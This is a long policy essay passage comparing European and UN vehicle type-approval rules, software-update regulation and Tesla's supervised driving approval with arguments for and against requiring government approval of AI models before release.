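An owner who imports a car or builds one at home can apply for individual approval, which covers that vehicle alone. The authority may not carry out destructive tests, since a crash test would leave the applicant with no car, so it has to rely on relevant information the applicant provides. A country can also waive some of the usual requirements for an individual vehicle if it sets alternative ones. Other countries must accept the approval unless they have reasonable grounds to believe that the alternative requirements are not equivalent to their own, or that the vehicle does not meet them.

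The evidence for such a car is much weaker than for a mass-produced one, but a mistaken approval puts only one unsafe car on the road. Similarly, a manufacturer can sell up to 1,500 cars of a type across the Union each year under reduced requirements. With AI, the number of copies is a poor guide to risk, because a single copy of a fine-tuned model on one company's servers can answer millions of people.

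Once a car is registered, changes by its owner fall mostly under national law. German law is strict about them. Under section 19 of the country's vehicle licensing regulations, the StVZO, a car's operating permit lapses automatically if someone alters the car in any of these ways:

- The change turns it into a different kind of vehicle from the one approved.
- The change is likely to endanger road users.
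- The change makes its exhaust emissions or noise worse.

After a change of this kind, the permit lapses without an official having to withdraw it. The owner may then use the car on public roads only for trips directly connected with getting a new permit.

Many tuned cars keep their permits because the rules make exceptions for tested parts. A manufacturer of lowering springs, for example, can get an approval or an expert report for their use on particular models. The owner has to follow the conditions in that document, which often include having an inspector check the installation promptly. If the springs have no such document, an expert may have to assess the whole car before the authority issues a new permit.

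Under this system, the owner must first judge whether a change affects the permit. A manufacturer reports a change and waits for the authority's decision, but a driver who fits a louder exhaust may not realise that the permit has lapsed. Routine inspections can reveal such changes long after the owner made them. Cars more than four years old are inspected every two years, or more often where a country requires it. *EU eyes tighter controls on odometer fraud and modern car systems inspections* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports a provisional deal that would also let countries require a safety assessment after a major accident.

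European law also restricts access to a car's security features. Independent garages need authorisation and must show that they run a legitimate business. Since a 2021 amendment, a garage does not qualify if it advertises or offers work that would worsen emissions, such as removing pollution controls or tampering with the engine control unit. These rules can make some harmful changes harder to carry out, so the European Union does not rely only on inspectors to find them afterwards. A developer could restrict fine-tuning in the same way only if it hosts the model and has not published the weights.

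### Which changes call for a retest

Under most of these rules, the duty to retest depends on which approved properties a change could affect. The size or cost of the change matters only as a clue to that. A new silencer can alter a car's noise but not how the car performs in a side impact, so nobody repeats the crash test. Changing a door panel may require a partial crash test because of where the panel sits, even though it costs far less than an engine.

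To apply the principle, engineers must know which parts affect which properties. They have learned this over decades of crash testing. The list of features in Regulation 95 records some of that knowledge, and the 8% limit on changes in mass turns part of it into a simple rule. It helps that a car's parts are physically separate, and engineers can usually explain why a change to the rear lamps will not weaken the front doors. Software has already made the effects of a change harder to trace, because one update can alter several functions of a car at once.

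Mistakes about which parts affect which properties of a car are hard to discover. If an engineer overlooks one of these effects, the authority treats a change to the part as a revision, and nobody runs the test that would have exposed the error. Sample tests at the factory and on the market may find it later, but authorities test few cars.

An AI developer cannot point to a physically separate part that a change has left untouched, as a car engineer can, because largely the same weights produce a model's answers about cooking and about explosives. Developers have to run experiments to find out whether fine-tuning a model for one purpose disturbs its other behaviour.

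An authority could respond by requiring every test to be repeated after every change. For cars this would be far too expensive, since each crash test destroys a vehicle. Many AI evaluations run automatically and leave the model intact, so repeating them all might be affordable except for the most frequent updates. It would cost more where specialists spend weeks looking for dangerous abilities by hand. The authority would not have to predict which results a change might alter, but it would still miss any effect that none of the tests measured.

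## How vehicle approval adapted to software updates and automated driving

A carmaker can now change how a car brakes or steers years after selling it, by sending new software over a mobile network. The older approval rules were not written for this, because design changes used to affect only cars that had not yet been built. Automated driving raised a different problem, because a car that drives itself meets far more situations than any test track can reproduce. Regulators responded to both problems in much the same way, by starting to examine how manufacturers work as well as the cars they make.

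### Approving the maker's update process

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), on software updates, came into force in January 2021. It requires a manufacturer to obtain a certificate for its software update management system, which is the set of procedures it uses to assess, check, record and deliver updates. The manufacturer can then apply for approval of a vehicle type, and must include the certificate's number in the application.

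To get the certificate, the manufacturer signs a declaration that it has the necessary procedures and will maintain them. The approval authority then audits those procedures. Britain's authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, explains in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that this work differs greatly from conventional approval because its staff assess a management system and interview people instead of measuring a vehicle. Unlike a European vehicle approval, the certificate expires, after three years according to the testing company UL Solutions. An expiry date makes sense because a company's procedures can get worse even if its products don't change.

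A companion text, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), requires a similar management system for cyber security. The two regulations complement each other because an attacker who took over the channel for brake updates could rewrite the brake software. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency, only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval under Regulation No. 155, and they must show that they manage the risks their suppliers introduce.

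An inspector also needs to know which approved software a given car is running, so the manufacturer assigns a software identification number to each regulated function. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* gives the example of steering, where the number RX79SWIN identifies all the software that contributes to the characteristics regulated by UN Regulation 79, however many control units it runs on. Braking and other regulated functions have their own numbers, according to a presentation by Zastrow (2021) of the carmaker Stellantis. Inspectors can read the numbers through the car's diagnostic port. If the car does not store them, the manufacturer must declare the software versions to the authority and update the declaration whenever the versions change.

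The number changes only when a modification leads to an extension or a new approval, so two cars with the same steering number can run slightly different steering code. The shared number means that both versions fall under the same approval. An inspector who wants to know exactly how they differ has to consult the manufacturer's records.

### One braking update, from code to car

Suppose the maker of the hatchback in the previous section finds two faults in its braking software. The brake controller stores some diagnostic messages with the wrong time. The anti-lock system releases pressure for slightly too long on wet roads, and the engineers want to change the release timing. The car is approved under UN Regulation 13-H, which covers passenger car braking.

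For each fix, the company works out which systems it could affect. The diagnostic fix affects only stored messages. The timing change may also affect stability control and automatic emergency braking, which slow the car through the same hardware and have their own UN regulations. The company must then consider whether entries in the approval documents need changing, whether the existing test results still cover the car, and whether any change to the car's functions affects its approval.

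For the diagnostic fix, the answer to each question is no, so the company can release it without asking the authority. The timing change alters behaviour that the technical service measured in the original brake tests, so the old results may no longer describe the car. The company has to take this change to the authority that granted the braking approval, which may want new tests before extending it. After that, the braking software gets a new number and the company can send out the update.

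The company must keep a record of both fixes. UNECE requires it to include:

- the purpose of the update and the systems it may affect
- which of those systems have type approval, and whether they still meet the requirements
- whether the company asked an authority for approval
- confirmation that the software passed its checks and that the company will install it safely and securely

The company must tell the owner what the update changes, how long it will take and which functions will be unavailable during installation. If installing it while the car is moving could be dangerous, the company must make sure nobody can drive the car until the installation has finished.

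The manufacturer therefore decides first whether the authority needs to be involved. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), the test is whether a change affects characteristics relevant to the approval. A company with a launch date to meet has some reason to conclude that it doesn't, and the authority may never look at the diagnostic fix unless an auditor picks its record. This is probably unavoidable when manufacturers issue many updates, but auditors can spot a missing record much more easily than a neatly documented engineering mistake.

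### Disputes over numbers, certificates and converted vans

The 1958 UN agreement focused on vehicles at the time of sale, but many of the arguments since 2025 concern cars already on the road. According to a November 2025 action plan listed on GlobalAutoRegs, Regulation 156 also requires manufacturers to show compliance at other times. It was unclear whether an authority could still extend an approval once the manufacturer had stopped building that type of vehicle, so that cars already sold could get new brake software.

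In April 2026, France proposed amending fifteen UN regulations to solve this problem. The amendments would let manufacturers seek approval extensions for registered cars after production had stopped. Manufacturers could also hold separate approvals for the software in registered cars and in new ones, without repeating tests. A version covering thirteen regulations went to the UN working party on automated and connected vehicles in May.

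Delegates also disagreed about which approvals need a software number. A 2026 paper to the task force on software updates interprets the rules as requiring one for every approval that the manufacturer assesses during an update, unless it plans no updates for that system. In April the task force did not decide whether approvals under the regulations on speed limiters, cyber security and software updates should need one.

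Germany raised a more basic problem in March 2026. In a case it had encountered, one authority had certified a manufacturer's management system and another had approved the vehicle, which made assessment and enforcement difficult. Germany proposed that the same authority do both. The United Kingdom replied that a management system covers a manufacturer's whole organisation, so the rule would have huge consequences for companies that use several authorities. It suggested that the authorities exchange information instead. By early May the two countries had joined France, Luxembourg and the Netherlands in a proposal on what approval authorities must do.

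Countries seem to trust each other's audits less than each other's crash tests. In September 2025, several delegations opposed automatic acceptance of other countries' management-system certificates, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*. Industry representatives replied that they might need automatic acceptance in some situations. The delegations' reluctance is understandable, because another laboratory can repeat a crash test, while the result of an audit depends on whom the auditors interviewed and how hard they pressed.

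Vans finished by a second company pose a separate problem, because that company may add electronics to a vehicle whose software it did not write and cannot inspect. The task force has set up a subgroup on approving components separately and has discussed simpler treatment for low-risk devices. In Europe, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency, the update rules have applied since July 2026 to new vehicles built by a single manufacturer, but will not apply to those completed in several stages until July 2029.

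### Filing and approving updates in China

China gives the government a larger role in individual updates. Under a joint notice issued in February 2025 by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the market regulator, manufacturers of connected cars must file over-the-air updates with the ministry before releasing them. If an update changes technical parameters in the vehicle's market approval, the manufacturer must first get the approval amended. If it repairs a safety defect, the manufacturer must also file it with the market regulator as a recall. Manufacturers may not use updates to conceal defects. A mandatory national standard on software updates, GB 44496-2024, has applied to newly approved vehicle types since January 2026. Like Regulation 156, it requires an update management system.

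Under this system, officials at least know about updates that look harmless, whereas a European authority may not. But a filing is useful only if someone has the time and skill to read it.

### From track tests to safety cases

UN Regulation 157, also in force since January 2021, covers cars that keep their lane on motorways while the driver attends to something else. It first allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and later up to 130 km/h. Some of its requirements are as exact as those of a crash test. If another car cuts in, for example, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact, measured as that car enters the lane, is greater than:

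v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

Here v is the difference in speed between the two cars. The first term is the margin needed to eliminate that difference by braking at 6 m/s², and the second allows about a third of a second to react. If the speeds differ by 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second, the system must avoid a collision whenever it has more than about 1.2 seconds to do so.

The formula covers one manoeuvre on one kind of road. No list of such formulas could cover everything that happens on a motorway, so Regulation 157 also requires an audit of how the manufacturer identified hazards and dealt with them. Later rules rely much more on such audits.

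The European Union's rules for driverless vehicles date from August 2022. Because the Union lacked experience with these vehicles, it kept them within the small-series limit of 1,500 vehicles a year of any one type. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepared the way for lifting this limit for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself and returns when called. The European Commission started with valet parking as the easiest case. The car may not exceed 30 km/h, and the system may operate only in the places and conditions for which the manufacturer designed it, known as its operational design domain.

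The tests for valet parking combine fixed scenarios with considerable judgement. Testers place an object behind a curve, at the foot of a ramp or in the middle of a parking space, and the car must detect it and stop. The manufacturer selects the relevant scenarios from a list, but the approval authority sets the criteria for passing and can demand extra scenarios. One apparent weakness is that the manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object" used in the tests, defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect. If the authority accepted too large an object, the tests would not show whether the car stops for a small child.

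Responsibility for automated vehicles is clearer than for many AI products. The manufacturer alone is responsible for compliance with the valet-parking requirements, even if another company operates the system in the car park. The manufacturer must also extend its safety management to suppliers and service providers through contracts or similar arrangements.

A new UN regulation, numbered 185 in draft, applies the same approach to automated driving in general. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the UN text took about ten years and its drafters chose a safety case over any single performance figure. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) explains how engineers build one for industrial machines.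 The engineers start with the claim that the system is acceptably safe and divide it into narrower claims until evidence can confirm each one directly. For a system that detects people, a narrow claim might concern how often it misses someone in several camera frames in a row.

They argue that AI components need this treatment because nobody can write down the correct output for every input. A conventional program has such a specification, and a tester can compare each requirement with the part of the program that fulfils it. In the same paper, they also propose monitoring the claims after deployment. For example, if the detector misses a person in more than five successive frames, the argument for its safety has failed, and the engineers must find out why, ideally before anyone is hurt.

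Under the draft regulation, manufacturers must set up an audited safety management system covering the automated driving system's whole life. They must show through simulation, track tests and road trials that the driving system performs at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They must also prove that their simulations are credible, record safety data in the car, and report on the system's performance once it is in use. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, the text relies more on these requirements than on strict test methods and pass marks.

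With such open-ended duties, much of the difficulty lies in defining the terms. In May 2026 an expert from Sentient Futures asked for animals to count as road users. Others pointed out that the draft already listed animal behaviour as something a system must handle, and some wondered whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The experts postponed the question.

The regulation is not yet in force. The UN's vehicle forum adopted it in June 2026, with a unanimous vote from the parties to the 1958 agreement that took part, as CTV News reported. A treaty notice from the UN (2026), dated 30 July, gives all 62 parties six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them (at least 13) object. The United States, Canada and China voted for an equivalent text under the separate 1998 agreement, which involves no mutual recognition.

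Countries that apply the new regulation will have to accept each other's approvals of driverless cars, and so each other's judgement of a safety case. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether the draft's competence requirements for approval authorities also applied to authorities that only receive an approval. The British delegate replied that they applied only to authorities that grant one, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A country could therefore have to admit driverless cars based on a safety case that its own officials cannot assess.

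### Tesla's supervised driving system

Tesla's system, until recently called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers, brakes and accelerates on ordinary roads while the driver watches. The driver remains legally responsible, so the rules for driverless cars do not apply. The system instead falls under UN Regulation 171 on driver assistance, but does not fully comply with it. Tesla therefore used the European exemption for new technology, which requires proof of at least equivalent safety. Ford had earlier used it for hands-free motorway driving.

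The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, granted Tesla's FSD Supervised provisional approval on 10 April 2026, valid only in the Netherlands. RDW issues about 50,000 approvals a year for vehicles and components, but it spent more than eighteen months on this one. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla's evidence included 1.6 million kilometres on European roads, more than 4,500 track scenarios and documents on more than 400 requirements. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* says the authority did over 1,000 test runs itself and tested for more than 3,000 hours, including in heavy city traffic and extreme weather. Its data experts also reviewed Tesla's statistics comparing test cars using the system with recent Teslas without it.

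RDW did not treat American experience as a substitute. Tesla uses different software in Europe, and RDW warned that the two versions are not comparable. By taking this strict view of what counts as the same product, RDW excluded by far the largest body of data on the system.

It also left the authority with little evidence on rare events. In the summer RDW reported that nearly 40,000 equipped cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands since the approval "without any relevant incidents". By a standard statistical rule, zero incidents over that distance shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about one per 8 million kilometres. Fatal crashes in ordinary Dutch driving are much rarer than that, so the record cannot show whether the system makes them more or less likely. The distance may also include driving with the system switched off.

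RDW became more cautious in how it described Tesla's system. Its approval announcement called the system safer than other driver assistance systems, but its later explanation said "at least as safe", which is closer to what the exemption requires. *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (The News International, 2026) reported that a Reuters investigation in October found the evidence thinner than Tesla claimed. Outsiders have difficulty settling the matter because RDW cannot publish the manufacturer's commercially sensitive material. The road safety group ETSC sent RDW a list of questions, including whether anyone had tested the system in other member countries and how reliably it detects that a driver is holding something.

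RDW requires Tesla to report on the system every month instead of the usual once a year, and it can investigate further or impose measures if it finds the data concerning.

In June, Shahan (2026) reported in *Tesla's Level 2++ Supervised Full Self-Driving Approved In Belgium* that Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium were among the first countries to accept the Dutch approval. Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), began its own assessment, paying particular attention to Finnish conditions. France objected to how the system handled speed and monitored drivers, and said in September that it would run its own tests.

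Tesla changed the system in response to these objections. The original version let drivers set a speed up to 50% above the limit, or 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. In November RDW approved a reduction to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). Drivers must now hold the wheel above 130 km/h, and the system warns inattentive drivers sooner (Jakobi, *Tesla Assisted Driving*). Tesla also renamed the system from Full Self-Driving, which critics considered misleading, to Tesla Assisted Driving.

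It is hard to see why an authority that had studied the system for eighteen months initially accepted the 50% margin. The extra scrutiny from countries that had not granted the approval seems to have corrected a real weakness. Under ordinary mutual recognition, those countries would have had to accept the first version.

About a dozen member countries had accepted the approval by early December. A committee of all 27 may vote on 15 December on extending it to the whole Union. Extension needs the support of at least 15 countries with 65% of the population. On 4 December France said it would vote in favour, and it has asked Tesla for closer monitoring on French roads, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). If the committee rejects the proposal, the national approvals lapse after six months. Tesla can then switch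 off the feature remotely, so provisional approval is less risky than it would be for a mechanical part.

### The bounded task of a car

An AI developer could adopt much of Regulation 156 with little change. It could assess each update before release, record its reasons, and undergo an audit every three years. The software identification numbers would be harder to copy because a model's weights are not divided by function the way a car's programs are, and a single number for the whole model would not narrow down what to retest.

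The safety case for a driving system also depends on features that a general-purpose model lacks. The system performs one task, and engineers can specify where and in what conditions it may drive. Human drivers provide a standard of comparison. If a valet-parking system reaches the limits of where it may operate, it can usually stop the car and wait. By contrast, customers may use the same AI model to draft a contract and to search a company's network for security flaws, and no single human standard covers both.

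An authority could approve a model only for stated uses, which would restore some of those limits. The developer would have to detect and prevent other uses, and its reports to the authority would omit any it failed to detect. Crashes usually leave wreckage, witnesses and a data recording, but a person who gets dangerous instructions from a model may leave no sign that the developer recognises. If the person runs an open-weight copy at home, the developer receives no data at all.

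## Arguments for and against requiring approval of AI models

A government could let developers release AI models without approval and make them pay for any harm that results. Economists were comparing approval with this kind of liability long before anyone proposed either for AI.

### Why liability may not be enough

Lawsuits discourage carelessness only if companies expect to lose money from them. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identified four factors that determine whether liability or safety regulation is preferable: whether companies or regulators know more about the risk, whether companies could pay for the harm in full, whether anyone would sue them, and how much each system costs to run.

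Two of these factors favour checking AI models before release. If a criminal uses a model to steal a hospital's records, the hospital may be unable to sue the developer because it never learns which model was used. A developer worth $50 billion could not pay for a $500 billion disaster, so the other $450 billion in damage gives it no financial reason for caution. Compensation also cannot undo an epidemic, and no court can retrieve weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Buyers put little pressure on developers to prevent these harms, because they know less than the developer about a model's dangerous abilities and have little reason to pay extra for safety when the harm falls on someone else.

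A developer knows more about its model than any official does. This favours liability, because the developer can choose precautions that an official would not think of. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) found that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone. This supports adding approval to liability rather than replacing liability with it.

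Liability also works badly when developers are too optimistic. Suppose that releasing a model would earn its developer $5 million, but the model has a 1% chance of being dangerous, in which case it would cause $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million. If the developer thinks the chance is only 0.1%, it expects to pay $1 million in damages and releases the model.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) analyses how to regulate AI when developers and society may disagree about its risks. In the paper's model, making developers pay for actual harm produces the best outcome if the two agree, but fails if developers are more optimistic. A tax set before release could correct for the optimism, but the regulator would need to know what the developer really believes, and the developer could lower its tax by pretending to be worried. The regulator does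 better by limiting the first release to a sample of users and then using the results to approve or withdraw the AI model.

This result depends on some strong assumptions. Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so their model cannot show that approval helps when the regulator is too pessimistic. The model has only one developer, so it leaves out domestic and foreign competition. If a release cannot be reversed, as with open weights, a trial on users loses its purpose, and the regulator must decide whether to allow the release based on what it already knows.

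Other economic work gives less support to strict pre-market approval. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani, 2022) compares liability, withdrawal and prior authorisation, and concludes that authorisation should be lenient wherever governments use it. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies activities whose harms become clear only after the activity has begun, when undoing it is costly. It finds that a regulator should sometimes commit in advance not to reopen a decision.

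### How the prospect of review changes testing

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a regulator's power to veto a release based on the results. If testing were the only requirement, a company could report bad results and release the product anyway. The regulator also needs the tests because it would otherwise have little evidence for deciding when to use its veto.

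Together, the two powers change a company's behaviour long before any official decides. The regulator usually demands stronger evidence than the company would want for itself, so the company tests more and follows the regulator's methods more closely. This testing accounts for most of the cost of approval. Drug companies also earn more from new products than from old ones, so even a profitable company needs to stay on good terms with the regulator. This incentive should be at least as strong for AI developers, whose models go out of date within months.

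An approval requirement may affect large and small companies differently. In *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, Carpenter and Ting model a company that knows more about its product than the regulator does and can run public experiments before applying. When the testing period is short, the regulator is more likely to approve bad products from large companies, which can test more cheaply, and to reject good products from small ones. When the testing period is long, the pattern reverses. AI reviews would probably be short, so if this result applies to AI, an authority should be most wary of applications from the largest developers.

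### When a gate lowers expected loss

A simple calculation shows how accurate the tests need to be. Let *p* be the chance that a new model is dangerous and *L* the loss from releasing a dangerous one. The test misses a share *m* of dangerous models and wrongly flags a share *f* of safe ones. Reviewing a model causes a loss *D* through delay, and wrongly holding back a safe model causes a further loss *H*.

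Expected loss without a gate = pL

Expected loss with a gate = D + pmL + (1 − p)fH

The gate pays when the harm it prevents, p(1 − m)L, exceeds the delay and false alarms it causes, D + (1 − p)fH.

This example uses invented numbers, and one unit of loss is the benefit lost when a model is released a month late. A review takes a month (*D* = 1), and a false alarm adds six more units of loss (*H* = 6). One model in 50 is dangerous (*p* = 2%), and releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 200 units. Without an approval requirement, the expected loss is 4 units per model.

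| Dangerous models missed | Safe models wrongly flagged | Expected loss with a gate | Effect of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.0 | saves 2.0 |
| 50% | 10% | 3.6 | saves 0.4 |
| 60% | 10% | 4.0 | breaks even |
| 80% | 10% | 4.8 | costs 0.8 |
| 10% | 50% | 4.3 | costs 0.3 |

With these numbers, requiring approval does more harm than good if the test misses more than about 60% of dangerous models, or if it catches nearly all of them but also flags half of the safe ones.

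Whether requiring approval is worthwhile depends heavily on *p*, the share of models that are dangerous, and *L*, the loss from releasing one. If a dangerous release caused a loss of 10,000 units instead of 200, requiring approval would be worthwhile even if the test caught only one dangerous model in a hundred. If only one model in 200 were dangerous and the loss stayed at 200 units, even a perfect test would only break even. Much of the dispute over approval is about these two numbers, which nobody can measure well.

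Testers know more about *m*. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines benchmarks such as AdvBench, which has 520 harmful prompts. If a dangerous model produces a harmful answer to one prompt in 100, a test of that size misses it about 0.5% of the time. The miss rate rises to 59% at one prompt in 1,000 and 95% at one in 10,000. The 59% rate is almost exactly the break-even point in the table.

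An authority that wants strong evidence needs far more prompts. Kaur gives a formula for how many harmless answers in a row it takes to show that a model's rate of harmful answers is half a given level rather than the full level. Cutting the odds of the higher rate by a factor of 100 takes 915 prompts if that rate is one in 100, but 92,097 if it is one in 10,000. Skilled attackers can provide the same evidence in far fewer attempts than a fixed list of prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a procedure draws harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed attempt then provides as much reassurance as harmless answers to about 4,400 prompts aimed at a one-in-1,000 behaviour. If an attack succeeds equally often against both kinds of model, its failure provides no reassurance.

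The calculation leaves out two ways in which requiring approval changes behaviour. First, developers may take more care because they expect a review. If this halved the share of dangerous models, requiring approval would be worthwhile even with a test that missed 80% of them, with an expected loss of 3.2 units. However, developers might not take more care if they expected such a poor test.

The second is that approval may make users less careful. *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) examined how approval affects consumers' initial confidence in a product. If users of approved models dropped their own precautions and a dangerous release therefore did 50% more damage, the test that misses half of dangerous models would go from a net benefit of 0.4 units to a net loss of 0.6.

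### The early case for licensing

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made an influential early case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The group included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They gave three reasons why ordinary regulation of AI uses would not be enough: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a released model, and abilities spread quickly. As an example of such spread, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with selected researchers in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on public websites.

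"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" (2023) proposes that governments consider requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly one to develop it. The authority would grant the deployment licence if the developer met set safety standards. Restrictions could vary with the assessed risk. A model with no sign of severe risk would face no extra restrictions, and one whose tests were inconclusive might be released under close monitoring for a year or so. If a model were dangerous only in some uses, its developer would have to add strong safeguards. A model with severe risks that nobody could reliably reduce would not be released.

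They supported licensing only for the riskiest activities, and only where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and no adequate alternative. They thought it could be excessive for the models of 2023. They also warned that rushed rules could become outdated and hard to change, and could even slow safety research. Amodei, who changed his mind three years later, is in effect arguing that the evidence of possible large-scale harm now exists.

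### Carpenter and Ezell's analysis

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that AI meets the conditions that make drug approval work. A drug regulator deals with an identifiable molecule from a known company. It knows most of the harms a drug can cause, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often each will happen. It can see that trials take place, because hospitals and outside scientists take part. Selling a new drug in secret is difficult, since insurers usually have to agree to pay for it.

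With AI, they argue, even the product is hard to define. Fine-tuning or the software around a model can change its risks, and a new model might be almost identical to an approved one. If regulators cannot tell which models are alike, they cannot apply what they learn from one to another. An earlier draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024), describes how a broad definition brings in so many applications that the authority examines each one less carefully and misses dangers, while a narrow definition lets dangerous models escape review. This objection applies to any kind of approval, because every authority has to say what its certificate covers.

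The harms are also deeply uncertain, because nobody can estimate the probability of some, and others may not have occurred to anyone. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators ran stress tests on financial institutions but did not imagine a severe enough fall in house prices. Carpenter suggests describing possible AI disasters in detail before trying to quantify them, much as military planners use war games. He adds that a horrifying scenario does not by itself justify the strictest rule. Unforeseen harms may be a bigger problem for vehicle-style approval than for drug-style approval, because a fixed test checks only for dangers its designers thought of, while a clinical trial can reveal side effects that nobody predicted.

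An attack written with one AI model can also spread through networks to other systems and to countries that never approved that model, whereas a drug mostly affects the people who take it. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that common minimum rules across countries matter far more for AI than for drugs.

Finally, a model can cause harm before it is released. A failed drug can sit on a shelf without endangering anyone, but thieves can copy the weights of an unreleased model and use them. Requiring approval only at release would not prevent this, so oversight would have to start earlier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that developers first notify the government of large training runs, then submit a safety case for each one, and perhaps eventually need permission, as companies do for a rocket launch. Anderljung and colleagues note that the United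 States already requires special certificates for experimental aircraft and registration for work with the most dangerous germs and toxins.

Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval for AI models. Large training runs need so much computing power that the companies supplying it could detect them, and a small number of developers would be easier to supervise. Drug approval took decades to develop. The American law of 1906 let officials inspect most drugs and remove them from the market, but not block them before sale. The United States began requiring approval before sale in the 1930s and proof that drugs work in 1962. Regulators could similarly start by requiring AI models to be registered and incidents to be reported, and so learn what to test for. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that under this gradual approach, a catastrophe could happen before regulators have learned enough to prevent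 it.

### Delay and the comparison with drugs

In a May 2026 article for the Center for Data Innovation, *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro argues that developers work in cycles of months, while safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. A review that long would make approval pointless because most models would be obsolete before release. But this is an objection to copying the timetable for aircraft or drugs. Most vehicle approvals take far less time, and the Dutch authority's long review of Tesla's driving system was an exception.

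A review can lose its benefit if it takes too long. In the worked example, extending the review from one month to three cancels the whole gain from the most accurate test. A legal deadline could prevent such delays, but if the law counted a missed deadline as approval, an overloaded authority would approve models it had never examined.

In response to the argument about lost benefits, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, argues that most economic gains will come from applying AI rather than developing it. Businesses could keep using existing models while a new one was under review. This only partly answers the argument, because some applications may need the new model's abilities.

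Castro also objects that drugs act on the body, while models are information products closer to software or speech, and the United States has long refused to require government permission before publication. If courts accepted this argument, it would count against approval modeled on vehicle regulation as much as approval modeled on drug regulation. The argument seems strongest for published weights and weaker for a hosted service that acts on a customer's behalf. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) treats restrictions on training, on the release of weights and on access to hosted models as separate measures. A legislature could therefore adopt only the restriction on hosted access, but that would exempt open-weight models, whose release is the hardest to reverse.

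### Political pressure, incumbents and capacity

A government that controls release can demand favours in return for it. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, an article for the James Madison Institute, Loesel (2026) argues that an administration might begin by requiring safeguards against cyberattacks and later ask why a model disagrees with its policies. He cites China, where a registration scheme became a licensing system as regulators began withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's ideology. Castro similarly argues that Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War could have gone very differently if the government had been able to hold up all the company's releases.

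Any veto can be abused, and the risk grows with the discretion officials have. If officials refuse to approve a car that has passed its crash test, the carmaker can point to the published limits, whereas drug approval leaves more room for judgement. Without well-founded pass marks, AI approval would probably start out closer to drug approval, with more room for abuse. Requiring written reasons and giving developers a right of appeal would help.

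Castro and Loesel both prefer voluntary testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, but this does not remove political pressure either. Castro notes that the government could impose conditions through its contracts with AI companies, leaving developers unsure how far its influence extends. Voluntary testing also depends on developers continuing to cooperate. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), which proposes supervision by contract as a first step, concedes that a laboratory could withdraw when a decision put years of work at stake, and that lasting oversight will need legislation.

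Approval may also protect established companies, because they can spread the cost of compliance over more revenue. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller developers. Lawmakers could also exempt models trained with less computing power, although *Who Can Say No?* warns that this would disrupt safe work if the threshold were too low and let dangerous models through if it were too high. However, Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval may work only in an industry with few companies, so a government might end up relying on the market concentration that critics fear.

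All these problems get worse if the authority has too few experts. It misses more dangerous models, takes longer over safe ones and relies on developers to explain their own products. Carpenter and Ezell note that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Even the well-established drug regulator struggles with follow-up. Five years after it approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 further studies they had promised. Outside laboratories could do much of the testing, as technical services do for cars, but the authority would still need staff who could judge the quality of the evaluations.

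### Rivals abroad

Castro argues that requiring approval in the United States would burden American companies while foreign developers kept releasing powerful models, including open-weight ones that anyone could download. But approval requirements usually cover imports, as they do for cars, and could also cover foreign companies' hosted AI services. They would be harder to enforce for foreign open-weight models, because downloads don't go through customs.

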